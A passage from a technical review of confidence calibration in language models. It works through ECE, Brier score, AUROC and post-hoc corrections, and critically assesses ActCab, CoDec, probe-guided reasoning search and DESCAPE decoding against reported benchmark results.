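| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is (0.10 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.16.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$:

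$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Here it comes to 0.17. Almost half of that comes from answer 3, which is wrong despite its score of 0.88.

AUROC can be counted directly from the pairs of right and wrong answers, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{\text{right} > \text{wrong}\} + \tfrac12\,\#\{\text{ties}\}}{\#\text{right}\times\#\text{wrong}}.$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79.

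Two other ways of scoring the same ten answers show how far the measures can diverge:

| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's scores above | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 for right answers, 0.25 for wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The constant score gives the same result as score A in the earlier example. The scores of 0.35 and 0.25 separate the answers perfectly, but their ECE and Brier score are the worst in the table because the confidence scores for the right answers are far too low.

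The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Group the answers by their exact score, and let group $g$ contain a share $w_g$ of the answers, with score $s_g$ and accuracy $a_g$. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g w_g (s_g-a_g)^2 \;-\; \sum_g w_g (a_g-a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a).$$

The Brier score can be split into three terms. The first penalizes miscalibration. The second rewards confidence scores that separate the answers into groups with very different accuracies. The third depends only on how often the model is right, so Brier scores from different models or question sets aren't directly comparable.

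### Reliability diagrams, bins and sample size

A reliability diagram plots each bin's share of right answers against its average score. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. In the example, the top bin lies below the diagonal because its average score is 0.90 but only 75% of its answers are right. The next bin lies above the diagonal, with an average score of 0.70 and all of its answers right. Unlike ECE, the diagram shows where the scores are too high or too low. It should also show how many answers each bin holds, because a point based on one or two answers means very little.

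ECE changes with the number of bins. The ten scores above have an ECE of 0.29 with ten bins, 0.16 with five, 0.07 with two and 0.04 with one. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in its neighbour. Comparisons are only fair if every method uses the same bins.

Too few answers have the opposite effect and make ECE look worse than it is. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the share of right answers in a bin will differ from the average score by chance. For a bin of $n$ answers with true accuracy $p$, the expected gap is roughly

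$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

On test sets the size of ActCab's, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03 with 1,000 answers, 0.05 with 420 and 0.06 with 293, if the scores are spread evenly over ten bins. Many of the differences reported for ActCab are no larger than these values.

### ActCab's results on Llama 2 7B

Liu and colleagues sampled Llama 2 7B's answers to the test questions and compared ActCab with five other ways of estimating confidence. Two of them adjust the model's token probabilities. One of these, temperature scaling, divides the model's logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed, by a single constant. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

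*LitCab* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) introduced both the LitCab method and the benchmark that the five question sets come from. LitCab is a linear layer that takes the model's last-layer activations and predicts a separate correction for each vocabulary token's logit. Because the corrections differ between tokens, LitCab can change which candidate is most probable, unlike temperature scaling. It adds just under 2% to the model's parameters, about 131 million for Llama 2 7B, compared with ActCab's 4,097.

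Each cell gives the ECE, with ten bins, and then the Brier score:

| Question set | ActCab | LitCab | Temperature scaling | Sequence likelihood | Self-consistency | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.056 / 0.179 | 0.101 / 0.169 | 0.165 / 0.193 | 0.171 / 0.196 | 0.145 / 0.163 | 0.516 / 0.468 |
| SciQ | 0.064 / 0.205 | 0.084 / 0.203 | 0.091 / 0.202 | 0.094 / 0.203 | 0.101 / 0.227 | 0.318 / 0.344 |
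| TriviaQA | 0.080 / 0.195 | 0.081 / 0.203 | 0.079 / 0.195 | 0.112 / 0.203 | 0.181 / 0.253 | 0.431 / 0.409 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.025 / 0.177 | 0.105 / 0.206 | 0.161 / 0.240 | 0.138 / 0.218 | 0.060 / 0.194 | 0.510 / 0.474 |
| WikiQA | 0.046 / 0.104 | 0.075 / 0.212 | 0.066 / 0.222 | 0.075 / 0.212 | 0.136 / 0.243 | 0.535 / 0.518 |
| Average | 0.054 / 0.172 | 0.089 / 0.199 | 0.112 / 0.210 | 0.118 / 0.206 | 0.125 / 0.216 | 0.462 / 0.443 |

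ActCab has the best average on both measures, and its ECE is 39% lower than LitCab's. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence for using activations instead of logits, but LitCab also uses the last-layer activations, though in a different way. Most of ActCab's advantage seems to come from its soft targets, since without them its average ECE was close to LitCab's.

The results for the individual question sets are more mixed than the averages. On TriviaQA, temperature scaling, which learns only one number, matches ActCab. On SciQ, ActCab's Brier score is slightly worse than that of all three methods based on token probabilities. On Natural Questions, ActCab's ECE is far better than self-consistency's, but its Brier score is worse (0.179 against 0.163). If both methods scored comparable answers, self-consistency must have separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better to make up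 for its poor calibration.

ActCab may not have done much better on Natural Questions than giving every answer the same score. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the sampled answers were right, but in a separate experiment, where ActCab picked one of four sampled answers to each question, 24.9% of its picks were right. At that accuracy, giving every answer a score of 0.249 would result in a Brier score of 0.187, barely worse than ActCab's 0.179. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different numbers of solved examples in the prompt.

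About four fifths of ActCab's average Brier advantage over LitCab comes from WikiQA, the smallest test set. Without it, ActCab averages 0.189 and LitCab 0.195. Better calibration can't explain the large difference on WikiQA, since an ECE of 0.075 adds only about 0.006 to the Brier score if the gap between confidence and accuracy is similar in every bin. Either ActCab separates correct from incorrect answers much better than LitCab, or the two methods scored different answers. Better separation is plausible, because in Chen and colleagues' tests ActCab ranked WikiQA answers far better than sequence likelihood did. Liu and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have helped settle the question.

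ActCab's lowest ECE, 0.025 on TruthfulQA, is below the 0.05 that chance would produce with 420 evenly spread scores. This could happen if most scores fall into two or three bins, or if Liu and colleagues sampled several answers per question. In the first case, some of the good calibration would come from scores that hardly vary.

### Correcting the scores after training

The usual alternative to soft targets is to correct the scores after training, with a function fitted to held-out labelled answers. Two such corrections are common.

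Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. If $z$ is the raw score before the sigmoid, the corrected score is $\sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$. An $\alpha$ below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5, and $\beta$ shifts all scores up or down. Platt scaling needs few labelled answers because it learns only two numbers, but it can't correct scores that are too high in two separate ranges and about right in between.

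Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. It puts the outcomes in order of score and averages neighbours wherever a higher score goes with a lower outcome. The ten answers above, from lowest score to highest, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so both become their average, 0.5. The next four end with a 0, so they all become their average, 0.75. The first two stay at 0 and the last two at 1. The method is weak with little data, since a corrected score of 1 here rests on just two right answers.

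Neither method can improve discrimination much. Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores as long as $\alpha$ is positive, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two scores.

Liu and colleagues did not try either correction on ActCab, and they also left verbalized confidence and self-consistency uncorrected. ActCab, however, learned from thousands of labelled answers, and a correction fitted to the same labels would have lowered the ECE of 0.462 for verbalized confidence. The table therefore shows fairly how the methods perform without added corrections, but it overstates a probe's calibration advantage over an output-based score with equal access to labels.

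Later evidence suggests that such a correction closes most or all of the calibration gap. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, trained classifiers on the activations of six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared them with corrected token probabilities. The tasks were multiple-choice questions (MMLU), calls to software tools (APIGen) and one-sentence summaries of scientific papers (SCITLDR). They measured calibration with smooth ECE, which replaces the bins with a weighted average over answers that have similar scores. Lower is better:

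| Score | MMLU | APIGen | SCITLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by bin accuracy | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by smoothing | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Classifier on late-layer activations | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

When smoothing was used, the corrected probabilities were at least as well calibrated as the activation-based scores. That correction has a slight advantage because smooth ECE uses the same smoothing method. The uncorrected probabilities are also an unusually weak starting point, because Subramani and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens without correcting for length, which gives longer outputs, such as tool calls and summaries, very low scores. Even so, the result shows that good calibration doesn't require access to a model's internals.

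A correction can also look better than it is when researchers pool different tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to several output-based scores for two commercial models, Sonnet and Gemini. The tasks ranged from answering factual questions to spotting deception and unsafe actions. The correction lowered the pooled ECE, but the ECE within individual datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. For example, if answers with a score of 0.7 are right 85% of the time on one dataset and 55% on another of equal size, the pooled ECE is zero even though the score is off by 0.15 on each.

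Corrections can help activation-based scores too. When Subramani and colleagues applied them to their own classifiers, smooth ECE generally fell, most clearly on summaries, though isotonic regression made one classifier slightly worse on tool calls. Their classifiers were random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, so the results don't show exactly how much a linear probe like ActCab's would gain.

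### Measuring whether a score helps with decisions

Subramani and colleagues found that the corrected token probabilities tended to stay close to the model's average accuracy. Like a constant 0.6, such scores do little to help someone decide which answers to trust. The researchers therefore proposed expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO), a measure based on the value of those decisions.

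Someone using a model can trust an answer or not. Let $U_{ct}$ be how much better it is to trust a right answer than to reject it, and $U_{ca}$ how much better it is to reject a wrong answer than to trust it. If an answer is right with probability $p$, trusting it is worthwhile when $p\,U_{ct} > (1-p)\,U_{ca}$, which is the same as

$$p > u, \qquad u = \frac{U_{ca}}{U_{ct}+U_{ca}}.$$

The number $u$ measures how risky the task is. If trusting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, $u$ is 0.9, and it only makes sense to trust answers that score above 0.9.

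EURO counts the right answers that the user trusts ($N_{tp}$) and the wrong ones that the user rejects ($N_{tn}$), weights them by their value, and divides by what an all-knowing judge would achieve:

$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{tp} + u\,N_{tn}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

It is 1 if every decision is correct and 0 if every decision is wrong. For the ten invented answers:

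| Scores | $u=0.2$ | $u=0.5$ | $u=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's scores | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.35 for right answers, 0.25 for wrong ones | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

The probe's scores are the most useful at all three levels. The perfectly ranked scores do badly at $u=0.5$ because they are so low that the user rejects every answer, but at $u=0.3$ they would lead to ten correct decisions.

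To compare methods with one number, Subramani and colleagues average EURO over all values of $u$, which they call AUC-EURO. This average is closely related to the Brier score. A right answer with score $p$ causes a loss of $1-u$ whenever $u \ge p$, and a wrong answer causes a loss of $u$ whenever $u < p$. Averaged over all $u$, these losses are

$$\int_p^1 (1-u)\,du = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^p u\,du = \frac{p^2}{2},$$

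or half the squared error in each case. If the model is right exactly half the time, the denominator of EURO is the same for every $u$, and AUC-EURO equals 1 minus the Brier score. At other accuracies, some risk levels count for more than others. EURO's main advantage is therefore that it shows how a method does at a particular level of risk. The average adds less to the Brier score than Subramani and colleagues suggest.

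AUC-EURO values also need a baseline, since even uninformative confidence scores get fairly high ones. A constant score of 0.5 gets 0.75 when half the answers are right. On tool calls, a constant score equal to the average accuracy got 0.777, so a value of 0.87 is a larger improvement than it may seem.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, Subramani and colleagues also tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression:

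| Score | Tool calls: smooth ECE | Tool calls: AUC-EURO | Summaries: smooth ECE | Summaries: AUC-EURO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.261 | 0.510 | 0.146 | 0.701 |
| Platt scaling | 0.025 | 0.788 | 0.082 | 0.781 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.021 | 0.795 | 0.082 | 0.778 |
| Corrected by bin accuracy | 0.028 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.779 |
| Classifier on late-layer activations | 0.063 | 0.872 | 0.087 | 0.784 |

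On tool calls, the activation-based classifier is less well calibrated than the corrected token probabilities but clearly more useful. Its advantage is largest for risky tasks, where $u$ is above two thirds and its AUC-EURO is 0.822, compared with 0.669 for Platt scaling. On summaries there is hardly any difference, so activations don't always contain much more information than token probabilities. Where activations do help, the classifier may need few labels. With Gemma 3 12B on tool calls, classifiers trained on the activations of 25 examples beat token probabilities corrected using 1,000.

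### Probes against the confidence a model states

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared probes with stated confidence on questions about future events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, writes out its reasoning, gives a short answer, and then states the probability that the answer is correct. The probe reads layer 21 of 36 towards the end of the reasoning. Instead of averaging the activations over the tokens, it summarizes how they vary together. Sarfati and colleagues also tested it on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, with simpler probes:

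| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

For the forecasting model, stated confidence and the probe's score rank answers equally well and differ only in scale. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 0.75 it was right only 44% of the time. Platt scaling or isotonic regression can correct this kind of error, but the ECE of 0.093 was computed on uncorrected probabilities. Fitting such a correction on a few hundred labelled forecasts would probably have brought the calibration of stated confidence close to the probe's.

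For the GLM models, the probes also seem to rank answers better, which no such correction could achieve. But a probe that reads the reasoning can benefit if the model has already written its answer or a probability there. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the AUROC advantage was still 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so that advantage could be due to chance.

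Sarfati and colleagues included corrected scores in a test on competition mathematics. They trained a probe on easier problems and tested it on 580 attempts at harder ones. For a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence, stated confidence after isotonic regression had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe ranked the attempts better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probabilities, the best of the alternatives. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe was better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270 for the best alternative, token probabilities corrected with isotonic regression. A correction learned on easy problems evidently doesn't always work on hard ones.

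In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why stated confidence can be so inaccurate. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, general knowledge and TruthfulQA. One prompt asked only for an answer, another only for the model's confidence that it could answer correctly, and a third for both. They trained one linear probe to predict how often the model would be right over 50 samples, and another to predict the confidence it would state.

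In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with observed accuracy after binning. On test questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations. The cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed to state its confidence accurately but does not use it.

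Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give similar scores because different parts of a model's activations are correlated, so perpendicular weights are weaker evidence than they may seem. When Miao and Ungar instead computed each direction as the difference between average activations for high and low values, the similarity between the directions reached 0.26 with the confidence-only prompt. It fell as low as −0.63 with the prompt that asked for both an answer and a confidence. A model's stated confidence may therefore depend a good deal on whether it has to solve the problem in the same response.

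Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to steer the confidence the model states, and report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Steering makes sense if the model has to express its confidence in words. An application that only needs a number can display the probe's score, which avoids a second generation and any change to the activations.

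## Choosing words and reasoning steps by confidence

CoDec, the decoding method that Liu and colleagues built on ActCab, uses confidence during generation. At each position, it compares a few possible next tokens and picks one based on both its probability and its ActCab score.

### How CoDec picks a token

CoDec repeats four operations for every token of the answer:

1. The model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary, and CoDec keeps the seven most probable as candidates.
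2. CoDec feeds each candidate to the model as if it were already part of the answer, and takes the candidate's last-layer activation $h_v$.
3. ActCab's weights turn this activation into a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. CoDec combines the candidate's probability $p(v)$ with its confidence and appends the candidate with the highest score:

$$s(v) = 0.3\,p(v) + 0.7\,\sigma(W\cdot h_v + b).$$

Liu and colleagues chose the weight of 0.3 by trying different values on held-out questions. When CoDec completes an answer, ActCab scores the whole answer from the average activation. ActCab also scores the answer that greedy decoding gives to the same question, and CoDec keeps its own answer only if it has the higher confidence.

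Their illustration is the question of where the Pilgrims first landed, with "Plymouth", "Provincetown" and "Pilgrimage" among the candidates. The numbers here are invented:

| Candidate | Probability | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.410 |
| Provincetown | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.495 |
| Pilgrimage | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.155 |

Greedy decoding would write "Plymouth", while CoDec writes "Provincetown", the correct answer. To see when this happens in general, let the most probable token have probability $p_1$ and confidence $c_1$, and let a rival have $p_2$ and $c_2$. The rival wins when $0.3p_2 + 0.7c_2 > 0.3p_1 + 0.7c_1$, which is the same as

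$$c_2 - c_1 > \tfrac{3}{7}\,(p_1 - p_2).$$

A less probable word is chosen if its confidence is higher by more than three sevenths of the difference in probability. "Provincetown" is 0.30 less probable than "Plymouth", so its confidence must be more than about 0.13 higher. It is 0.25 higher, so "Provincetown" is chosen.

One token's probability can trail another's by at most 1, so a confidence lead of more than 3/7, or about 0.43, wins however improbable the token is. The rule also hardly distinguishes between unlikely and absurd tokens. A confidence lead of 0.005 is enough for a token with a probability of 0.0001 to beat one with a probability of 0.01, which is 100 times more likely. Only the limit of seven candidates keeps absurd tokens out, and it sometimes fails. In the middle of a name, one continuation may have nearly all the probability, leaving the other six candidates close to arbitrary.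 CoDec therefore depends heavily on the probe not giving any of those six a very high score by mistake.

### An answer-level probe applied to single tokens

ActCab's probe is trained on activations averaged over whole answers. CoDec can apply it to one token at a time because the probe is linear, but the resulting confidences may not be calibrated.

Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them. Suppose the linear scores of individual tokens vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The average over nine tokens then has a standard deviation of 1, so a typical nine-token answer gets a confidence between 0.27 and 0.73, while a typical single token gets one between 0.05 and 0.95. The real effect is probably smaller because neighbouring tokens are not independent, and it disappears for one-token answers. But for sentences, the token confidences are likely to be too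 extreme, and CoDec gives them 70% of the weight.

It's also unclear what a single token's confidence should mean, since a token like "There" or "the" can't be right or wrong by itself. The most sensible reading is the chance that an answer continuing from that token will be right. But ActCab was trained only on complete answers, so it wasn't trained to predict this. In one of the failed examples below, greedy decoding wrote "10000 meters" and CoDec wrote "1000 meters". Llama 2 writes numbers digit by digit, so the two answers first differ where the probe has to score one more zero.

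Feeding the candidates to the model may also distort their scores. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reads activations only at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, on the grounds that the activations of generated tokens mix the model's knowledge with the answer it has already begun. CoDec can't do this because the activation at the end of the question is the same for all seven candidates, so it has to feed in each candidate to get different scores. After "Plymouth", however, the model continues as if Plymouth were the answer, and a high score may partly reflect how easily the sentence continues from there. Using the last layer makes this more likely, since the model computes next-token probabilities from the same vector that ActCab reads.

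Some evidence suggests that activations contain the kind of information guided decoding needs. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations predict a solution's correctness better than simple signals such as its length and token probabilities. Early in the reasoning, activations add little when comparing solutions to different questions, once the difficulty of the question is taken into account, but they still separate two solutions to the same question. However, telling two lines of reasoning apart is a different task from choosing among seven possible next tokens.

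The final check, which keeps whichever of the guided and greedy answers has the higher ActCab confidence, adds limited protection. ActCab's confidence in a whole answer depends on the average of its tokens' linear scores, and CoDec already favors tokens with high scores when it generates the guided answer. The guided answer will therefore tend to get higher confidence than the greedy one, whether or not it is right. The check mainly catches cases where a high-scoring early token leads to low-scoring later ones. It can't catch the probe's own mistakes, because it uses the same weights on the same activations. Taking the higher of two noisy scores also inflates the chosen answer's confidence.

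Liu and colleagues don't test token guidance and the final check separately, or report how often the check rejects the guided answer. It's therefore unclear whether CoDec's largest gains, which are on TruthfulQA, come from better word choices or from choosing between two finished answers. Running CoDec without the check would show how much the guidance contributes. Applying the check to a greedy answer and a beam search answer would show how much ActCab helps when it only chooses between finished answers. The probe's examples of correct answers in these experiments were reference answers, so the guidance may also partly push the model towards their wording.

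### What the guidance costs

CoDec avoids most of the delay of running seven candidates through the model by processing them in parallel as one batch. It then reuses the result for the winning candidate, because the pass that produced that candidate's activation also produced the probabilities for the next position. The model therefore makes one pass per token, as in greedy decoding, but each pass processes seven candidates.

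With Llama 2 7B on an A100 graphics card, CoDec generated 24.76 tokens per second, 15% slower than greedy decoding at 29.07. Liu and colleagues report a slowdown of "less than 14%" because they compare CoDec with ITI, which edits activations and ran at 28.79 tokens per second. The slowdown would be larger on a server that already fills its batches with other users' requests. A graphics card writing a single answer spends much of its time loading the model's weights, which leaves spare capacity for six more candidates, but full batches use up that capacity.

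These figures probably leave out the time needed to generate the complete greedy answer that the final check uses for comparison. Liu and colleagues don't mention this step when they discuss speed. If the two answers are equally long and the model writes one after the other, each token of the final answer takes 1/24.76 + 1/29.07 ≈ 0.075 seconds. That is about 13 tokens per second, less than half the speed of greedy decoding. CoDec could avoid most of this delay by running the greedy answer as an eighth member of the batch, but Liu and colleagues don't say that it does.

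### The failures on SciQ

On the science questions of SciQ, CoDec's accuracy was 63.9% for Llama 2 7B, where greedy decoding got 64.8%. For Llama 3 8B it was 72.5% against 72.6%, and only Llama 2 13B improved, from 70.5% to 71.1%. Liu and colleagues list several questions that both methods got wrong:

| Question | Reference | Greedy decoding | CoDec |
|---|---|---|---|
| About how tall can mid-ocean ridges be? | about 2 km | 10000 meters | 1000 meters |
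| What is the term for the total kinetic energy of moving particles of matter? | thermal energy | kinetic energy | temperature |
| What do most living things use to make ATP from glucose? | oxygen | ATP synthase | ATP synthase |
| What is the most abundant metal of the Earth's crust? | aluminum | iron | iron |

They conjecture that the model lacks the knowledge to answer such questions, and that a single linear layer can't supply it. When asked what has about 6,200 known species, CoDec replaced one wrong guess, "mammals", with another, "birds". On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the model has seen both the myth and the truth in training, so CoDec only has to steer it towards the truth.

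This explains why CoDec doesn't help on SciQ, but not why accuracy falls, since the model evidently had what it needed to answer the questions that greedy decoding got right. A drop of 0.9 points on 1,000 questions means CoDec made about nine more answers wrong than it corrected, a difference small enough to be noise. Grading may also account for part of the drop, if the test used the word-overlap rule that accepts "kinetic energy" but not "temperature".

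The question about the Earth's crust also fits the explanation badly. It is a standard textbook fact that aluminum is the most abundant metal in the crust, so "aluminum" was probably among the seven candidates. If it was, and the probe scored it below "iron", then the probe failed and a better one might have succeeded. No probe could have helped if "aluminum" wasn't a candidate. Checking how often the first token of the right answer is among the seven would distinguish these cases across the whole dataset and show the highest accuracy CoDec could reach.

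### Scoring whole reasoning steps

Scoring statements instead of tokens avoids some of the problems with tokens, because a statement can be true or false and it makes sense to ask how likely it is to be right. Chen and colleagues apply their probe, which reads selected attention heads, to steps in a chain of reasoning. In one of their examples, the question is whether coral is an animal or a plant. One candidate for the third step is that coral polyps catch plankton with their tentacles, which leads to "animal". Another is that they perform photosynthesis using yellow algae, which leads to "plant".

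The probe's training matches this use. Each training example consists of a question, the steps so far and one more step, labelled true or false. While the model reasons, beam search proposes several candidates for the next step. The probe reads the last token of each candidate $C$ and gives it a confidence $\beta(C)$. The method averages this with the geometric mean of the step's token probabilities, $\bar P(C)$:

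$$\text{Score}(C) = 0.5\,\beta(C) + 0.5\,\bar P(C).$$

It appends the best candidate to the chain and repeats until the model gives a final answer. With equal weights, a less probable step is chosen when its advantage in confidence is larger than its disadvantage in mean probability. The probe therefore has a smaller weight than in CoDec, but its influence may still be large, because averages over many tokens usually differ less between candidates than single-token probabilities do.

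Chen and colleagues compared this search with four alternatives. Few-shot prompting writes a single chain of reasoning after a few solved examples. Self-consistency samples several complete chains and takes a majority vote on their answers. Self-evaluation runs the same search but has the model judge each step by prompting. A process reward model is a separate model that scores the steps. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of text questions, two of them school mathematics, one logic and two yes/no questions about facts:

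| Model | Few-shot | Self-consistency | Self-evaluation | Process reward model | Confidence probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.2 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 56.4 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.2 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 69.9 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 77.6 |

The probe has the best average every time, but for the Llama 2 models it beats the best alternative by only 0.6 to 1.5 points. The most informative comparison is with self-evaluation, which uses the same prompts and search settings and differs only in how it scores a step. The probe beats it by 1.7 to 3.2 points on Llama 2, so reading the activations seems to work better than asking the model about its own steps.

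On the last model in the table, which learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the process reward model score almost the same (77.6 against 77.5). On GSM8K, the larger set of maths problems, the probe-guided search lowered accuracy to 84.0%, from 85.3% for a single chain. Most of the average gain over few-shot prompting comes from the logic questions, where accuracy rose from 90.4% to 96.8%. One plausible reason for the limited benefit is that a model trained to write long reasoning already catches many of its own mistakes, leaving fewer for a probe to find. This matters because current systems resemble that model more than they resemble Llama 2.

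Results were similarly mixed for models that also take images. With LLaVA 13B, the search scored 39.3%, compared with 37.3% for the best alternative. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, its average lead was only 0.1 points, and on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, it scored 82.0%, below the 86.0% for few-shot prompting.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the scoring rule with a random choice among the candidate steps. Accuracy fell sharply for Llama 2 13B, often below that of few-shot prompting, so the choice of step matters. But a random choice ignores the candidates' probabilities as well as the confidence. Picking the most probable candidate would have tested the probe better, and their main comparison doesn't include this. They also had Llama 2 7B revise any chosen step with a confidence below 0.5, which raised the average only from 53.3% to 53.7%.

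A step-level search also needs a probe that recognises bad steps, and a probe that predicts the final result well may not recognise them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains a confidence probe on whether the final answer was right. The probe is well calibrated on new problems and adds information beyond what a classifier can get from the text. Yet at the last step, it scores one type of failed solution higher than near misses. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by labelling individual steps, but these labels are harder to obtain.

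### Penalising words that depend heavily on fact recall

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, return to single tokens but avoid running each candidate through the model. Their method, DESCAPE, uses a different signal. Every layer of a language model contains a small network called an MLP block, and earlier research linked these blocks in the middle layers to the recall of facts. Ryu and colleagues switch off the blocks in seven consecutive layers and measure how far the probability of a token $v$ falls:

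$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v).$$

A value of 3 means the token is about 20 times less probable without those blocks. To find the best layers, they tried five overlapping ranges on trivia questions the model had answered correctly and kept the range with the largest average effect. This was layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B.

The signal is close to zero for function words such as "of" and high for names, numbers and answers. In wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, extreme values were more common for the false words than for the other words. DESCAPE treats these extreme values as a warning.

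Computing the signal directly takes a second pass through the model with the blocks switched off. Ryu and colleagues therefore train a small three-layer network to predict it. The network reads the activation at the current position, together with the vector that the model uses to represent the candidate token, so it can score all the candidates at once. DESCAPE then runs a beam search with five partial answers and twelve candidates for each, and scores every candidate as

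$$\log p(v) \;-\; 0.5\,\max(0,\hat\delta(v)-3) \;+\; 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,0.5\le\hat\delta(v)<3\,],$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the predicted signal. The last term is a bonus of 0.3 for candidates with a moderate signal.

Ryu and colleagues use the example of a question about which country in Northern Europe has had the best scores since 2015 in PISA, an international test of school pupils. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Finland" has a probability of 0.5 and a signal of 5, and "Estonia" has a probability of 0.2 and a signal of 2. "Estonia" then scores higher, at −1.61 + 0.30 = −1.31, than "Finland", at −0.69 − 1.00 = −1.69. With these signals, "Estonia" would score higher whenever it was at least 27% as probable as "Finland". Unlike CoDec, DESCAPE uses the logarithm of the probability, so a very improbable token starts with a much lower score.

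Ryu and colleagues describe the signal as the result of switching off part of the model, "rather than a factuality label". The network that predicts it gets no information about whether an answer was correct, so the signal is not a probability of being right. Correct answers also depend on fact recall. In one test on questions the model had answered correctly, the signal for factual words averaged 9.9 more than for function words, well above the level of 3 at which the penalty starts. A penalised token may therefore be true, and what matters is whether its signal is higher than those of competing tokens.

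The results depend strongly on the model and the measure. FActScore splits a generated biography into individual claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

| Model | Decoding | TruthfulQA, True\*Info | FActScore | Natural Questions, exact match | TriviaQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Greedy | 44.4 | 47.1 | 10.1 | 35.7 |
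| | Beam search | 44.9 | 44.9 | 7.7 | 53.6 |
| | DESCAPE | 48.5 | 67.2 | 1.8 | 39.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Greedy | 41.6 | 47.0 | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| | Beam search | 42.6 | 48.2 | 0.4 | 41.2 |
| | DESCAPE | 43.4 | 47.9 | 0.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Greedy | 39.7 | 40.7 | 11.1 | 48.1 |
| | Beam search | 41.5 | 41.4 | 8.0 | 48.4 |
| | DESCAPE | 42.2 | 40.8 | 8.0 | 49.6 |

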